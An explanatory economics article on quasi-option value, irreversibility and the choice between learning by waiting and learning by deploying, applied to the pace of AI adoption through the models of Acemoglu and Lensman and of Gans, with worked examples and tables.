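# Deploying AI to learn about it, or waiting: when action is the only source of information

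## What it means to learn by waiting and to learn by acting

To find out whether a new technology does harm, people can learn by waiting, which means holding it back while evidence accumulates from tests, research or the passage of time, or learn by acting, which means using it and watching the results. Economists have analysed this choice since the 1970s, when the usual case was whether to develop a tract of wild land, and have since applied the theory to business investment and climate policy.

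More recently they have applied it to artificial intelligence. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) modelled a society that learns about the risks over time and concluded that it should adopt the technology gradually. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) found that learning through real-world adoption generally favours going faster. AI developers give a related reason for releasing their systems step by step. Should whoever controls an AI system hold it back while nobody can tell whether it will do harm, or deploy it to find out? Does the answer change if only deployment could settle the matter?

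### A choice over two periods

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each period people use it. It may also be harmful, in which case each period of use does damage of 3, for a net loss of 2. The decision-maker puts the probability of harm at 0.4 and plans for two periods, the present and a later one. Gains and losses in the later period count 0.9 times as much as those today (a discount factor of 0.9).

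One period of use then has an expected return of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and two periods have one of −0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38. Someone who had to choose today between using the technology permanently and never using it would reject it, for a return of 0.

Now suppose that the truth comes out between the two periods, whatever anyone does. A decision-maker who has waited will then use the technology only if it is harmless. Today, that plan is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. All of this value comes from learning the truth, because without it the decision-maker would face the same expected loss of 0.2 in the second period, refuse again, and end up with nothing.

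Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general result from a property of averages. Write A for the later value of going ahead, B for the later value of holding off, and E for an expected value. Then

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

On the left, the decision-maker picks the better course after seeing the news, and on the right, picks the course that looks better on average before seeing it. The left side is never smaller than the right. The two are equal when no possible news would change the choice, and then waiting for the news gains nothing.

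### Option value and irreversibility

The difference between the two sides is called quasi-option value, a concept that goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that, in some important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits and justifies some restriction. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year and called the result the "irreversibility effect". In both analyses, a step taken now cannot be undone later, and information arrives in the meantime.

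The option value of waiting is the whole gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Quasi-option value is the part that comes from being able to use the information, and it is the part that an irreversible step loses. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the remainder "simple option value", the value of being able to start later even if no information arrives.

An example with a lower probability of harm, 0.25, shows the effect of irreversibility. One period of use then has a positive expected return, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25, so the project would pass a conventional cost-benefit test. The table compares three plans, still assuming that the truth becomes known between the periods. In the second row, the decision-maker can stop at no cost, and the damage ends when the use ends.

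| Plan | Value if the probability of harm is 0.4 | Value if it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, with no way back | −0.38 | 0.475 |
| Start now, stop if the news is bad | 0.34 | 0.925 |
| Wait for the news, then decide | 0.54 | 0.675 |

At a 0.25 probability of harm, the decision-maker should start at once if stopping is possible and wait if it is not, even though the technology, the benefit and the odds are the same. When stopping is possible, the news is equally useful whether the decision-maker started or waited, so only the first period's expected return affects the choice. Starting is worthwhile if that return is above zero, which means the probability of harm is below one third. When stopping is impossible, starting now also gives up the chance to act on the news. The break-even probability therefore falls to about 0.21, and the expected return in each period must reach about 0.375,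 rather than just exceed zero, to justify starting at once.

Traeger's decomposition shows where the gap comes from. At a probability of 0.25, starting now irreversibly has a net present value of 0.475. The simple option value, from starting later with no news, is 0.225 (0.9 × 0.25), and the quasi-option value is 0.45. Traeger's rule is to start now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of these two values, 0.675, which it does not here.

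Irreversible steps can still be worth taking. If the probability of harm were 0.1, an immediate and permanent start would be worth 1.33 and waiting only 0.81. Arrow and Fisher made the same point, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote them in *Quasi-Option Value* against the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused the value of the information to someone who waits, which is never negative, with the net advantage of waiting over starting, which can be. With a probability of harm of 0.1, the information is still worth 0.18 to someone who waits, but waiting is worth 0.52 less than starting.

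The terms "option value" and "quasi-option value" have often been confused. In environmental economics, option value is an older concept that measures the difference between what people would pay in advance to keep something available and the benefit they can expect from it. It depends on their dislike of risk and can be negative, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. Quasi-option value doesn't require a dislike of risk; the decision-maker in the example considers only expected values. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, writing on investment, used "option value" to mean how much more a decision is worth when it can be postponed than when it must be made now or never. Fisher held that their measure and quasi-option value were the same. Traeger, extending a correction that Mensink and Requate published in 2005, shows that they can differ. In the example, both are 0.54 when the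 probability of harm is 0.4, but when it is 0.25, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.2 and the quasi-option value is 0.45. Both methods recommend waiting, so the difference in what they measure doesn't change the decision.

In real cases, unlike in the model, irreversibility comes in degrees. After a farmer clears a primary forest, a secondary forest may grow back that looks similar but has a different ecology. Waiting can also be irreversible, as in the OECD chapter's example of global warming. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on controlling emissions, but they may also be unable to undo the warming that builds up while they wait. The simple model leaves out this harm from delay.

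There is little evidence on the size of quasi-option value. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that it justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa and found that a year's chance to learn more was worth over 75% of average willingness to pay. That sample is small, and stated willingness to pay is an unreliable measure.

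### Prior and posterior

In the example the truth comes out all at once. Evidence is usually weaker than that, and Bayes' law is the rule for how far it should move a belief. Baley and Veldkamp (2021), in *Bayesian Learning*, a survey of how economists model the forming of beliefs, give it as

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A once B has happened. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior.

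Suppose a test of the technology passes a harmless version 80% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time. If the prior probability of harm is 0.4, the chance that the technology is harmful and passes is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. After a pass, the posterior probability of harm is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 0.25. After a failure, it is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67.

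A pass therefore moves the decision-maker from the first column of the table to the second. It justifies starting something that can be stopped, but not something that can't, as long as the decision-maker will still learn the full truth later.

Nobody can predict which way the test will move the belief. A pass has a probability of 0.64 and a failure 0.36, and the two posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, average to the original 0.4. The test is useful because its results lead to different decisions. If the test result were the only new information between the periods, waiting for it would be worth 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.144, about a quarter of what the full truth is worth. A weaker test, whose pass left the probability of harm above one third, would be worth nothing, since the decision-maker would refuse either way.

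### News that comes anyway, and news that comes only from the act

So far, the information has arrived regardless of what the decision-maker did. Economists call this passive learning. For example, a family planning a Saturday picnic will know the weather by that morning whether or not they have bought the food. In other cases, the information comes only from acting. Baley and Veldkamp describe a line of models, beginning with Boyan Jovanovic's in 1979, in which a worker and a firm learn how well they suit each other only from the work the worker produces, so they can't find out by waiting to start. Economists call it active learning when someone acts partly to get such information.

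Definitions of passive learning vary as well. Baley and Veldkamp count information as passive when a person picks it up as an unintended by-product of trading or working. For the timing of a risky step, Fisher and Hanemann's distinction is more useful. They call learning "dependent" if the step itself generates the information and "independent" if it does not. Learning that is passive in this second sense can still take money and effort. Researchers who screen wild plants for medicines spend both, but they can do it without anyone clearing the land, so their results count as independent for the decision about clearing. Fisher and Hanemann's contrary case is oil off the California coast. A company will probably learn whether a structure on the seabed holds oil in commercial quantities only by drilling exploratory wells, and drilling is already a form of development.

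When research costs money, it is worth buying only if its price is below the value of the information it provides. In the example, with a prior of 0.4, a decision-maker should pay up to 0.54 today to learn the full truth and up to 0.144 for the imperfect test.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that their conclusions about quasi-option value hold only for independent learning, not for dependent learning. They treat how often dependent learning occurs as an empirical question. They thought it uncommon in environmental disputes, because the doubt there is mostly about what development would destroy, which biologists can study in advance. They made that judgement about forests and coastlines in 1985, and it does not settle which kind of learning applies to the harms of AI.

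The phrase "learning by doing" fits the dependent kind well, but economists had already given it another meaning. Arrow (1971), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, offered experience as part of the explanation for growth in income per head that increases in capital per worker could not account for. The essay *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* says he was struck by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright's finding that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a type fell in proportion to N to the power of −1/3, so the eighth airframe takes half the hours of the first. Wright's builders were getting better at making a thing, whereas people who learn by doing about uncertain harms are finding out whether the thing is safe to have, and may do so without getting any better at making it.

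### From building to adoption

With AI, "the act" covers several steps, and each provides a different kind of information. Once a system is built, the developer's staff can test it and learn what it does under conditions that somebody thought to set up. Deployment begins when people put the system to real use, which can happen entirely inside the company. Employees who work with it every day find errors that the tests missed, but they are a small group, they know the product, and few of them are trying to misuse it.

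Release is deployment to outsiders. It brings in users whose purposes the developer did not foresee, including some the developer would have turned away, and shows how the system holds up against them. Adoption is how widely an economy or a society then uses what developers have deployed, and some harms appear only when use is widespread. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists the harms of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as hard to assess without real market deployment.

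Even releasing a system may not be enough to learn about harms that depend on wide adoption. Whether AI replaces workers, for example, depends on how many employers reorganise their work around it. If few employers adopt a system after its release, the developer would learn a good deal about misuse by individuals but almost nothing about the system's effect on jobs.

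## Why waiting pays when information arrives on its own

Nobody could learn about AI's effect on jobs by holding AI back if that effect became visible only with wide adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that society learns about the technology's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. Their model, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, is the fullest version of the case for waiting that economists have applied to AI. With the parameters they chose, an ideal planner would take about 40 years to let the technology spread through the whole economy.

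### Two technologies and a possible disaster

The model's economy has many sectors, and each can produce with an old technology or a new one. Both technologies improve over time, but the new one improves faster. At every moment, a planner chooses each sector's technology to maximize the expected total of output minus damage, with later years discounted. The planner is risk-neutral, like the decision-maker in the two-period example.

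Acemoglu and Lensman call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Their examples are mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy. They measure damage as lost output, and they acknowledge that this may not suit the risk of human extinction.

After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology suffers damage equal to δ times the technology's quality, where δ differs between sectors. In the main version of the model, the damage is at least as large as everything the sector produces with the new technology, so the planner wants every sector to return to the old one. But with probability η, a sector that was using the new technology when the disaster struck cannot switch back. In the paper's example, once secondary school students use large language models, it may be impossible to end the practice, even after it is clear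 that they learn less.

Irreversibility therefore works differently here than in the two-period example, where starting could not be undone. In this model, a sector can freely stop using the new technology at any time before a disaster. It risks getting stuck only if it is using the technology when the disaster happens.

### No news is good news

The planner does not know whether the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster, and μ is the probability that it is. If it is, the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. For as long as no disaster has happened, Bayes' law gives

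dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The minus sign means that belief in a coming disaster falls with every quiet year. Suppose the prior is 20% and λ = 0.05, so that a dangerous technology takes an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. It gets through its first year without one about 95% of the time, while a harmless technology always does. After one quiet year, the probability that the technology is dangerous is 0.2 × 0.951 / (0.2 × 0.951 + 0.8), or 19.2%. The formula gives the same drop, 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008.

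Learning is slow as long as no disaster happens. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4 and halve about every 14 years without a disaster, so the probability of danger falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. There is also a nearly 13% chance that the disaster happens within the first 20 years, in which case the probability of danger rises to 100%.

### When a sector should switch

Write O and N for the current quality of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ for their growth rates, and ρ for the discount rate. A further number, α, measures how well the new technology suits the sector. Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

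αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now, and the right side is the expected loss. The factor μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster comes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is all the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus all the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing stream of yearly amounts into its value today.

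In one example, a sector has δ = 2 and α = 1, its new technology improves by 2.6% a year and its old one by 2%, and the discount rate is 4%. Both technologies start at the same quality. After 20 quiet years, the new technology produces about 12.7% more than the old. Getting stuck would lose about 130 times the old technology's yearly output, and with η = 0.5 the chance of it is about 0.21% a year. The expected loss is then 27.5% of yearly output, more than twice the gain, so the sector should stay with the old technology. Ten years later, the gain has grown to 19.7%, and the yearly chance of getting stuck has fallen to 0.13%, which lowers the expected loss to 17.9%. The gain overtakes the expected loss at about year 29, and the sector should switch then.

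Solving the condition for δ gives a damage threshold, L:

L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gₒ)],

where q is the logarithm of N/O, the quality gap between the technologies. A sector should switch when its δ is below L. The threshold rises as the belief in a disaster falls and as the quality gap widens, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. That is why optimal adoption is gradual.

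The path is also typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Expected damage depends on μ multiplied by δ, so when the belief halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the excess damage. If the belief shrinks by a similar percentage each year, the threshold rises by a larger amount each time, even though learning slows down as μ gets small. The convexity is less certain than the gradualness, though. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that when sectors differ in how much they would gain from the technology instead of how much damage they would suffer, learning pushes the path towards a quick start and a slower finish.

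The switching condition includes the planner's current belief but not what the planner expects to learn later, so a planner who expected no further news would make the same choice today as one who expected to know the truth next year. Starting rules out no later choice unless the disaster strikes, so Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value does not affect the decision. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equations, learning happens at the same speed on every adoption path, although they write that gradual adoption "enables greater learning". Gradual adoption is worthwhile because it keeps most of the economy unexposed in the early years, when a disaster is most likely.

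### Forty years to full adoption

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the old technology's growth at 2% a year, the trend for developed economies, and the discount rate at 4%. They base the new technology's growth on a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues at McKinsey that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth up to 2040. They use 0.6 points in one case and 1.8 in the other. Damage is equally likely to take any value from one to five times a sector's output, α is 1, half of the sectors using the technology get stuck in a disaster, and λ is 0.05.

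They plot the resulting paths and report full adoption after about 40 years in the slower-growth case and almost 60 in the faster one. The shares below come from putting the same parameters into the formula for L.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
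| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6% growth, the first sector switches after about 18 years and the last after about 43. Without any risk of disaster, every sector would switch immediately after the start, as soon as the new technology was at all better. If the risk existed but the planner learned nothing and the planner's belief stayed at 20%, the first sector would wait 37 years, and only about 1% of sectors would have switched by year 40, compared with 78% with learning.

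The prior of 20% is a judgement. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser misuse. In the latest round of that survey, run by AI Impacts in December 2024, the median answer was 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied. Estimates are much higher for smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, gives a median expert probability of 62% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This figure can't simply replace the 20%, because such an event is far milder than the model's disaster, which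 wipes out the whole output of every sector that gets stuck.

Errors in the prior change the planner's timetable only moderately. The planner reaches full adoption in year 43 with a prior of 20%, in about year 32 with a prior of 10%, and in about year 57 with a prior of 40%.

The values of λ and η are less well supported, since the paper gives no evidence for either. λ sets both how dangerous each year of use is and how much the planner learns from a year without a disaster. Suppose the average wait for a disaster were 100 years instead of 20. After 40 years without one, the planner would still put the chance of an eventual disaster at 14%, yet about 90% of sectors would have switched, because the danger in any single year would be so low. So a planner can have good reason to go ahead without having learned much. Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about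 the parameters, and their figure of 40 years is best taken as an illustration of how slow a reasonable path can be, not as an estimate for AI.

Most S&P 500 firms have not waited to start using AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2025 and cites the model's case for gradual adoption, found mentions of AI adoption for 82% of the firms. These mentions are not directly comparable to adoption in the model, because a mention can mean a small pilot, while a sector that switches in the model changes its whole production process. Still, the early adoption is consistent with the model's result that firms left to themselves adopt sooner than the planner would.

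### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology is adopted earlier but then spreads more slowly. When the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the first sector switches after about 9 years instead of 18, because the technology is already well ahead of the old one. The slower-growing technology overtakes it in adoption at about year 22, and by year 40 its adoption is 78%, compared with 30% for the faster-growing one.

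Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement favors slower adoption. First, damage in their model scales with the technology's quality, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm each year in the sectors that cannot abandon it. At a 4% discount rate, a stream of damage that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Second, waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

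The effect is strongest near the point where the model stops working. The model's sums are finite only if the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, which here means a growth advantage of less than two percentage points over the old technology. The upper half of the McKinsey forecast range exceeds that limit, so the model cannot be applied to the fastest growth that the forecasters considered possible.

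The result also reverses if damage doesn't scale with capability. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman fix each sector's yearly damage at its initial size. The new technology's output then eventually outgrows the damage, so even a sector that gets stuck with the technology will eventually be better off having it, and sooner if growth is faster. Adoption is therefore much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up further. Solving the appendix's condition numerically gives full adoption after about 21 years at 2.6% growth and about 10 years at 3.8%, compared with 43 and 59 years when damage scales.

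Faster growth also favours earlier adoption in sectors with small damages, because a sector stuck with the technology after a disaster still has a positive net output, which grows with the technology. Some delay can be worthwhile, though, because a disaster in the early years would leave the sector with a technology that, after damages, is temporarily worse than the old one. If the planner is unsure whether damages will be small or large, the chance of large ones lengthens the wait, even when the expected damage is small.

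Acemoglu and Lensman argue that, for generative AI, it is more natural to assume that damages scale with capability, because a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This seems right for most kinds of misuse, since attackers benefit from the same improvements as everyone else. It fits their example of schools less well, because students can't lose more than everything they would have learned, however good the models become. The general case for gradual adoption holds under either assumption, but the claim that faster progress calls for a slower rollout holds only for harms that grow with capability and outweigh the benefits.

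Waiting may also give people time to reduce the harm itself, for example through new laws or safety research, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits*. The model leaves this out. In it, time changes only what the planner believes about the disaster, and the disaster's severity depends on the technology's quality, however long people wait. On the other hand, Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

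### Learning that does not depend on use

All of these paths assume that the disaster's arrival rate, and therefore the speed of learning, is the same however many sectors use the technology. This is a strong assumption. In the calibration with 2.6% growth, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the planner's belief in a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over that time, exactly as it would if every sector were using it. A disaster in year 10 would do no damage, because no sector would be exposed, but the planner would still learn from it that the risk was real. The planner's evidence in those years has to come from tests, research or small-scale use that the model doesn't count as adoption.

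Acemoglu and Lensman say they made the assumption for simplicity, and that it is "not unreasonable" because people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some harms. A developer's staff, for example, can find out that a system helps to write malicious code before any customer has used it. But this defence supports only the weaker claim that people can learn a good deal before adoption is widespread. The equation requires that they learn just as fast with no adoption at all.

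In the 2023 version, Acemoglu and Lensman called this assumption a "natural benchmark" that also kept the model tractable, and both versions list removing it as the first topic for future work. They write that early adoption might increase the risks, but might also help society learn about misuse in general or about how to use the technology safely in a particular sector, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point about learning when the working paper came out in July 2023, adding that society may learn most from early adoption if it is selective. He also named two considerations in favour of speed that the model omits: rival countries with less reliable safety procedures, and the danger that a regulator makes matters worse, for instance by driving development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

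Later economists have singled out this assumption. According to Economic Policy's summary of his reply, Gans accepts the model's logic but says it depends on "lab learning", which he doubts can reveal the harms that matter. Koh and Sanguanmoo classify it as a model of learning by waiting alone, and build their own in which both the scale of a technology and the passage of time produce information. The two sources can also depend on each other. For example, a small trial lasting decades and a large rollout lasting a month would both miss a side effect that appears only after many people have used something for many years.

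If learning depended on use, the switching condition would have another gain term for what the planner learns when one more sector adopts. If adoption also made a disaster more likely, that added risk would enter as a loss.

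## How the answer changes when only deployment gives information

Before anyone applied these models to AI, economists noticed that the case for waiting weakens when people can learn about a step only by taking it. Freeman made this point in 1984 about developing wild land, and Miller and Lad (1984) made it independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information, and they thought the point needed no algebra.

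### Paying for information with a first step

Suppose a company can build a plant for 100 that will earn 300 if a new process works and nothing if it fails. The process has a 0.3 probability of working, and the company can find out whether it does only by first spending 10 on a pilot plant. If the company commits to both stages today, it expects to lose 20 (0.3 × 300 − 110). If it can stop after the pilot, it expects to gain 50 (0.3 × 200 − 10). The pilot plant is therefore worth building even though it will probably show that the process fails. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived funding rules for projects like this, in which the funder can review each stage using the latest information.

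In a 1993 article on investments of uncertain cost, Pindyck drew a further distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, which can both affect the same project. The builders of a power station find out how difficult the work is only by doing it, and that uncertainty favours starting early. Uncertainty about the prices of steel and labour favours waiting, because those prices change whether or not the builders have started.

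In these examples, the first step costs money but leaves the company free to stop. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considered the harder case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information. He showed that the irreversibility effect can then disappear for some sizes of commitment, and used the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also called *Quasi-Option Value*, had already written that learning of this kind undermines the standard results, but added that in many circumstances people learn more by conserving, since a forest left standing, for example, can still be studied.

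The irreversibility effect can also fail when information arrives on its own. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, gave an example where a decision-maker who expects better information should keep fewer options open. The example relies on a benefit that rises and falls in waves as use increases, so that over one range, extra flexibility makes the information less valuable. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replaced part of the wave with a straight line and recovered the usual result. They judged such failures to be special cases of little practical importance. That judgment doesn't cover learning by doing, because the signals in their model arrive whatever the decision-maker does.

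All this work concerns how the first step changes the value of later information. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds if that value increases with flexibility. When the inflexible step itself produces the information, the value can increase as flexibility falls, and the prospect of learning then becomes a reason to act. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* gives a general condition for comparing first decisions with and without later information, and also covers active learning.

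### The model that Gans set against a pause

Gans was responding to calls to slow AI down, especially a March 2023 open letter. The letter, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Economic Policy's summary of Gans's reply, the argument for a pause is that people could learn about the harms during it, so the argument fails if nobody can learn anything in that time.

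The letter asked laboratories to pause training a successor to GPT-4, but Gans treats it as a call to pause adoption. During a training pause, people would have kept using GPT-4 and producing evidence about it. His argument therefore applies more directly to a ban on releasing or using a system than to the pause the letter requested.

His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 (none) and 1 (full), which can stand for the number of users or the range of uses. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d. Lower levels bring proportionally less of each. Since d is larger than b, nobody should use a technology they know is harmful. As before, μ is the prior probability of harm. The discount factor is δ, which stood for damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

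The central assumption concerns detection. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. Full adoption always reveals the harm, half adoption reveals it half the time, and with no adoption the planner learns nothing. A harmless technology never raises an alarm, so an alarm is conclusive. Silence only lowers the probability of harm, to

μ̃ = μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

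If the prior probability of harm is 0.4 and half the economy adopts the technology, that probability falls to 0.25 when no harm is detected in the first period. Passing the imperfect test described earlier gives the same posterior, but here the planner has to expose half the economy to get it. If the technology is harmful, it does damage in the first period even if the planner doesn't detect it.

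The running example has b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the planner should adopt the technology only if b is greater than μd, so μ must be below b/d, or 0.333. Gans calls a planner optimistic if μ is below this limit and pessimistic if it is above.

### If the planner can undo adoption

After an alarm, the planner stops. After silence, the planner adopts the technology in full if the remaining probability of harm is low enough, and otherwise drops it. The value of starting at level x is therefore

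V(x) = x(b − μd) + δ × max[0, b − μd + μx(d − b)].

The first term is the expected return in the first period. Inside the brackets, b − μd is the expected return from full adoption in the second period, given the original probability of harm. The term added to it, μx(d − b), is the probability of discovering a harm multiplied by the net loss that the discovery avoids.

An optimistic planner should choose full adoption, because both terms increase with x. The planner would make the same choice without the prospect of learning. At a prior of 0.25, that prospect raises the value of the plan from 0.475 to 0.925 but doesn't change the first-period choice.

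For a pessimistic planner, learning can change the decision. At a prior of 0.4, the first period has an expected return of −0.2 for full adoption and proportionally less for partial adoption. Below x = 0.25, the planner pays this cost for nothing, because even a silent first period would leave the probability of harm above one third. At x = 0.25 the plan is worth −0.05. Beyond that, each further step in adoption adds more to the expected savings than to the first-period loss, so the value climbs, passes zero at about x = 0.35 and reaches its highest point at full adoption:

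V(1) = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34.

This is the same 0.34 as in the earlier table for starting now with the option to stop if the news is bad. Waiting was better in that table, with a value of 0.54, because the news came whether or not the AI was deployed. Here a planner who waits learns nothing, faces the same unfavourable odds in the second period and ends up with 0. Waiting loses its value only because the source of the information has changed, since the planner's beliefs, the benefit, the damage and the freedom to stop are all the same.

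Full adoption is worthwhile whenever b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is above zero. Solving for μ gives the limit

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

which is 1.9/3.9, or 0.487. For any prior between 0.333 and 0.487, the planner should adopt the technology throughout the economy despite expecting it to do more harm than good in the first period. The expected loss is the price of finding out.

That limit depends heavily on how long the planner can use the answer. In the example, the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If the technology instead remained in use forever, with the same discount factor, all the later periods together would count nine times as much as the first. Replacing δ with 9 in the formula raises the limit to 0.833. A planner who was 80% sure the technology was harmful would then still do better to adopt it everywhere for one period than never to try it.

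That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that the planner can withdraw the technology completely and at no cost, and that one period of use does no damage that outlasts the period. Larger damage also lowers the limit, which falls to 0.174 with d = 10 and two periods. So the argument best supports experiments with technologies whose harms are moderate and end when people stop using them.

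### If the planner cannot undo it

Gans then considers the opposite extreme, in which second-period adoption can't be lower than first-period adoption. After an alarm, the planner has to live with the harm from the share x that has already adopted, but can still keep the technology out of the remaining 1 − x. As long as silence would persuade the planner to adopt in full, the value becomes

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

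When a share x of the economy has adopted AI, the chance of discovering a harm is x, and the share that can still benefit from the discovery is 1 − x. The value of the information therefore depends on the product x(1 − x). This is zero with no adoption, because the planner discovers nothing, and also zero with full adoption, because the planner can no longer act on what it discovers. The information is worth most when x is one half.

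Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best level of partial adoption:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

The planner adopts more than half if the expected single-period return is positive, and less than half if it is negative. At a prior of 0.3, the formula gives x = 0.5 + 0.1/1.08, or 0.59. That plan is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption at once and 0.09 for waiting a period and then adopting without having learned anything.

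Full adoption remains best when μ is below b/(d + δ(d − b)), which is 0.208. This is the same break-even probability as in the earlier comparison between an irreversible start and waiting for news that was certain to come. When almost everyone else has adopted, the last few potential adopters will learn the truth whatever they do, so they should hold back above the same probability as a decision-maker who can learn by waiting.

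A pessimistic planner has much less reason to experiment than in the reversible case. At a prior of 0.35, the best level of adoption is 0.46, and the plan is worth 0.088. At 0.4, the formula gives an adoption level of 0.36, but that plan is worth −0.086, so the planner should not start. At a prior of about 0.375, the value of the best plan reaches zero, and the best level of adoption drops suddenly from 0.41 to zero.

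The table shows the best level of first-period adoption for several priors, with the value of the whole plan in brackets.

| Prior probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 (1.045) | 1 (1.315) | 1 (1.045) |
| 0.25 | 1 (0.475) | 1 (0.925) | 0.78 (0.497) |
| 0.30 | 1 (0.190) | 1 (0.730) | 0.59 (0.280) |
| 0.35 | 0 (0) | 1 (0.535) | 0.46 (0.088) |
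| 0.40 | 0 (0) | 1 (0.340) | 0 (0) |
| 0.50 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

These figures follow from the objectives in Gans's January 2024 draft, but three of the draft's formulas do not. The formula for the reversible limit has d − δb instead of d + δb, which would raise the limit to 0.905, a prior at which full adoption loses 1.63. The formula for partial adoption is also different. The third formula gives an upper limit of 0.424 for irreversible adoption. This is the highest prior at which the planner would continue after silence, but the draft does not check whether the whole plan is worth more than zero.

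### When learning speeds adoption up and when it slows it down

The corrections don't change the directions of Gans's main result. He compares each kind of learning with no learning and asks whether it makes first-period adoption more or less attractive.

| Kind of learning | Reversible adoption, any planner | Irreversible adoption, optimistic planner | Irreversible adoption, pessimistic planner |
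|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Accelerate | Delay | Accelerate |
| Lab learning | No change | Delay | No change |

In the bottom row, if the technology is harmful, a laboratory discovers this with a fixed probability λ. (In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ was the yearly rate at which disasters arrive.) First-period use doesn't change this probability, so if adoption is reversible, the planner adopts whenever the immediate return is positive. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner has the familiar reason to wait for the laboratory's findings.

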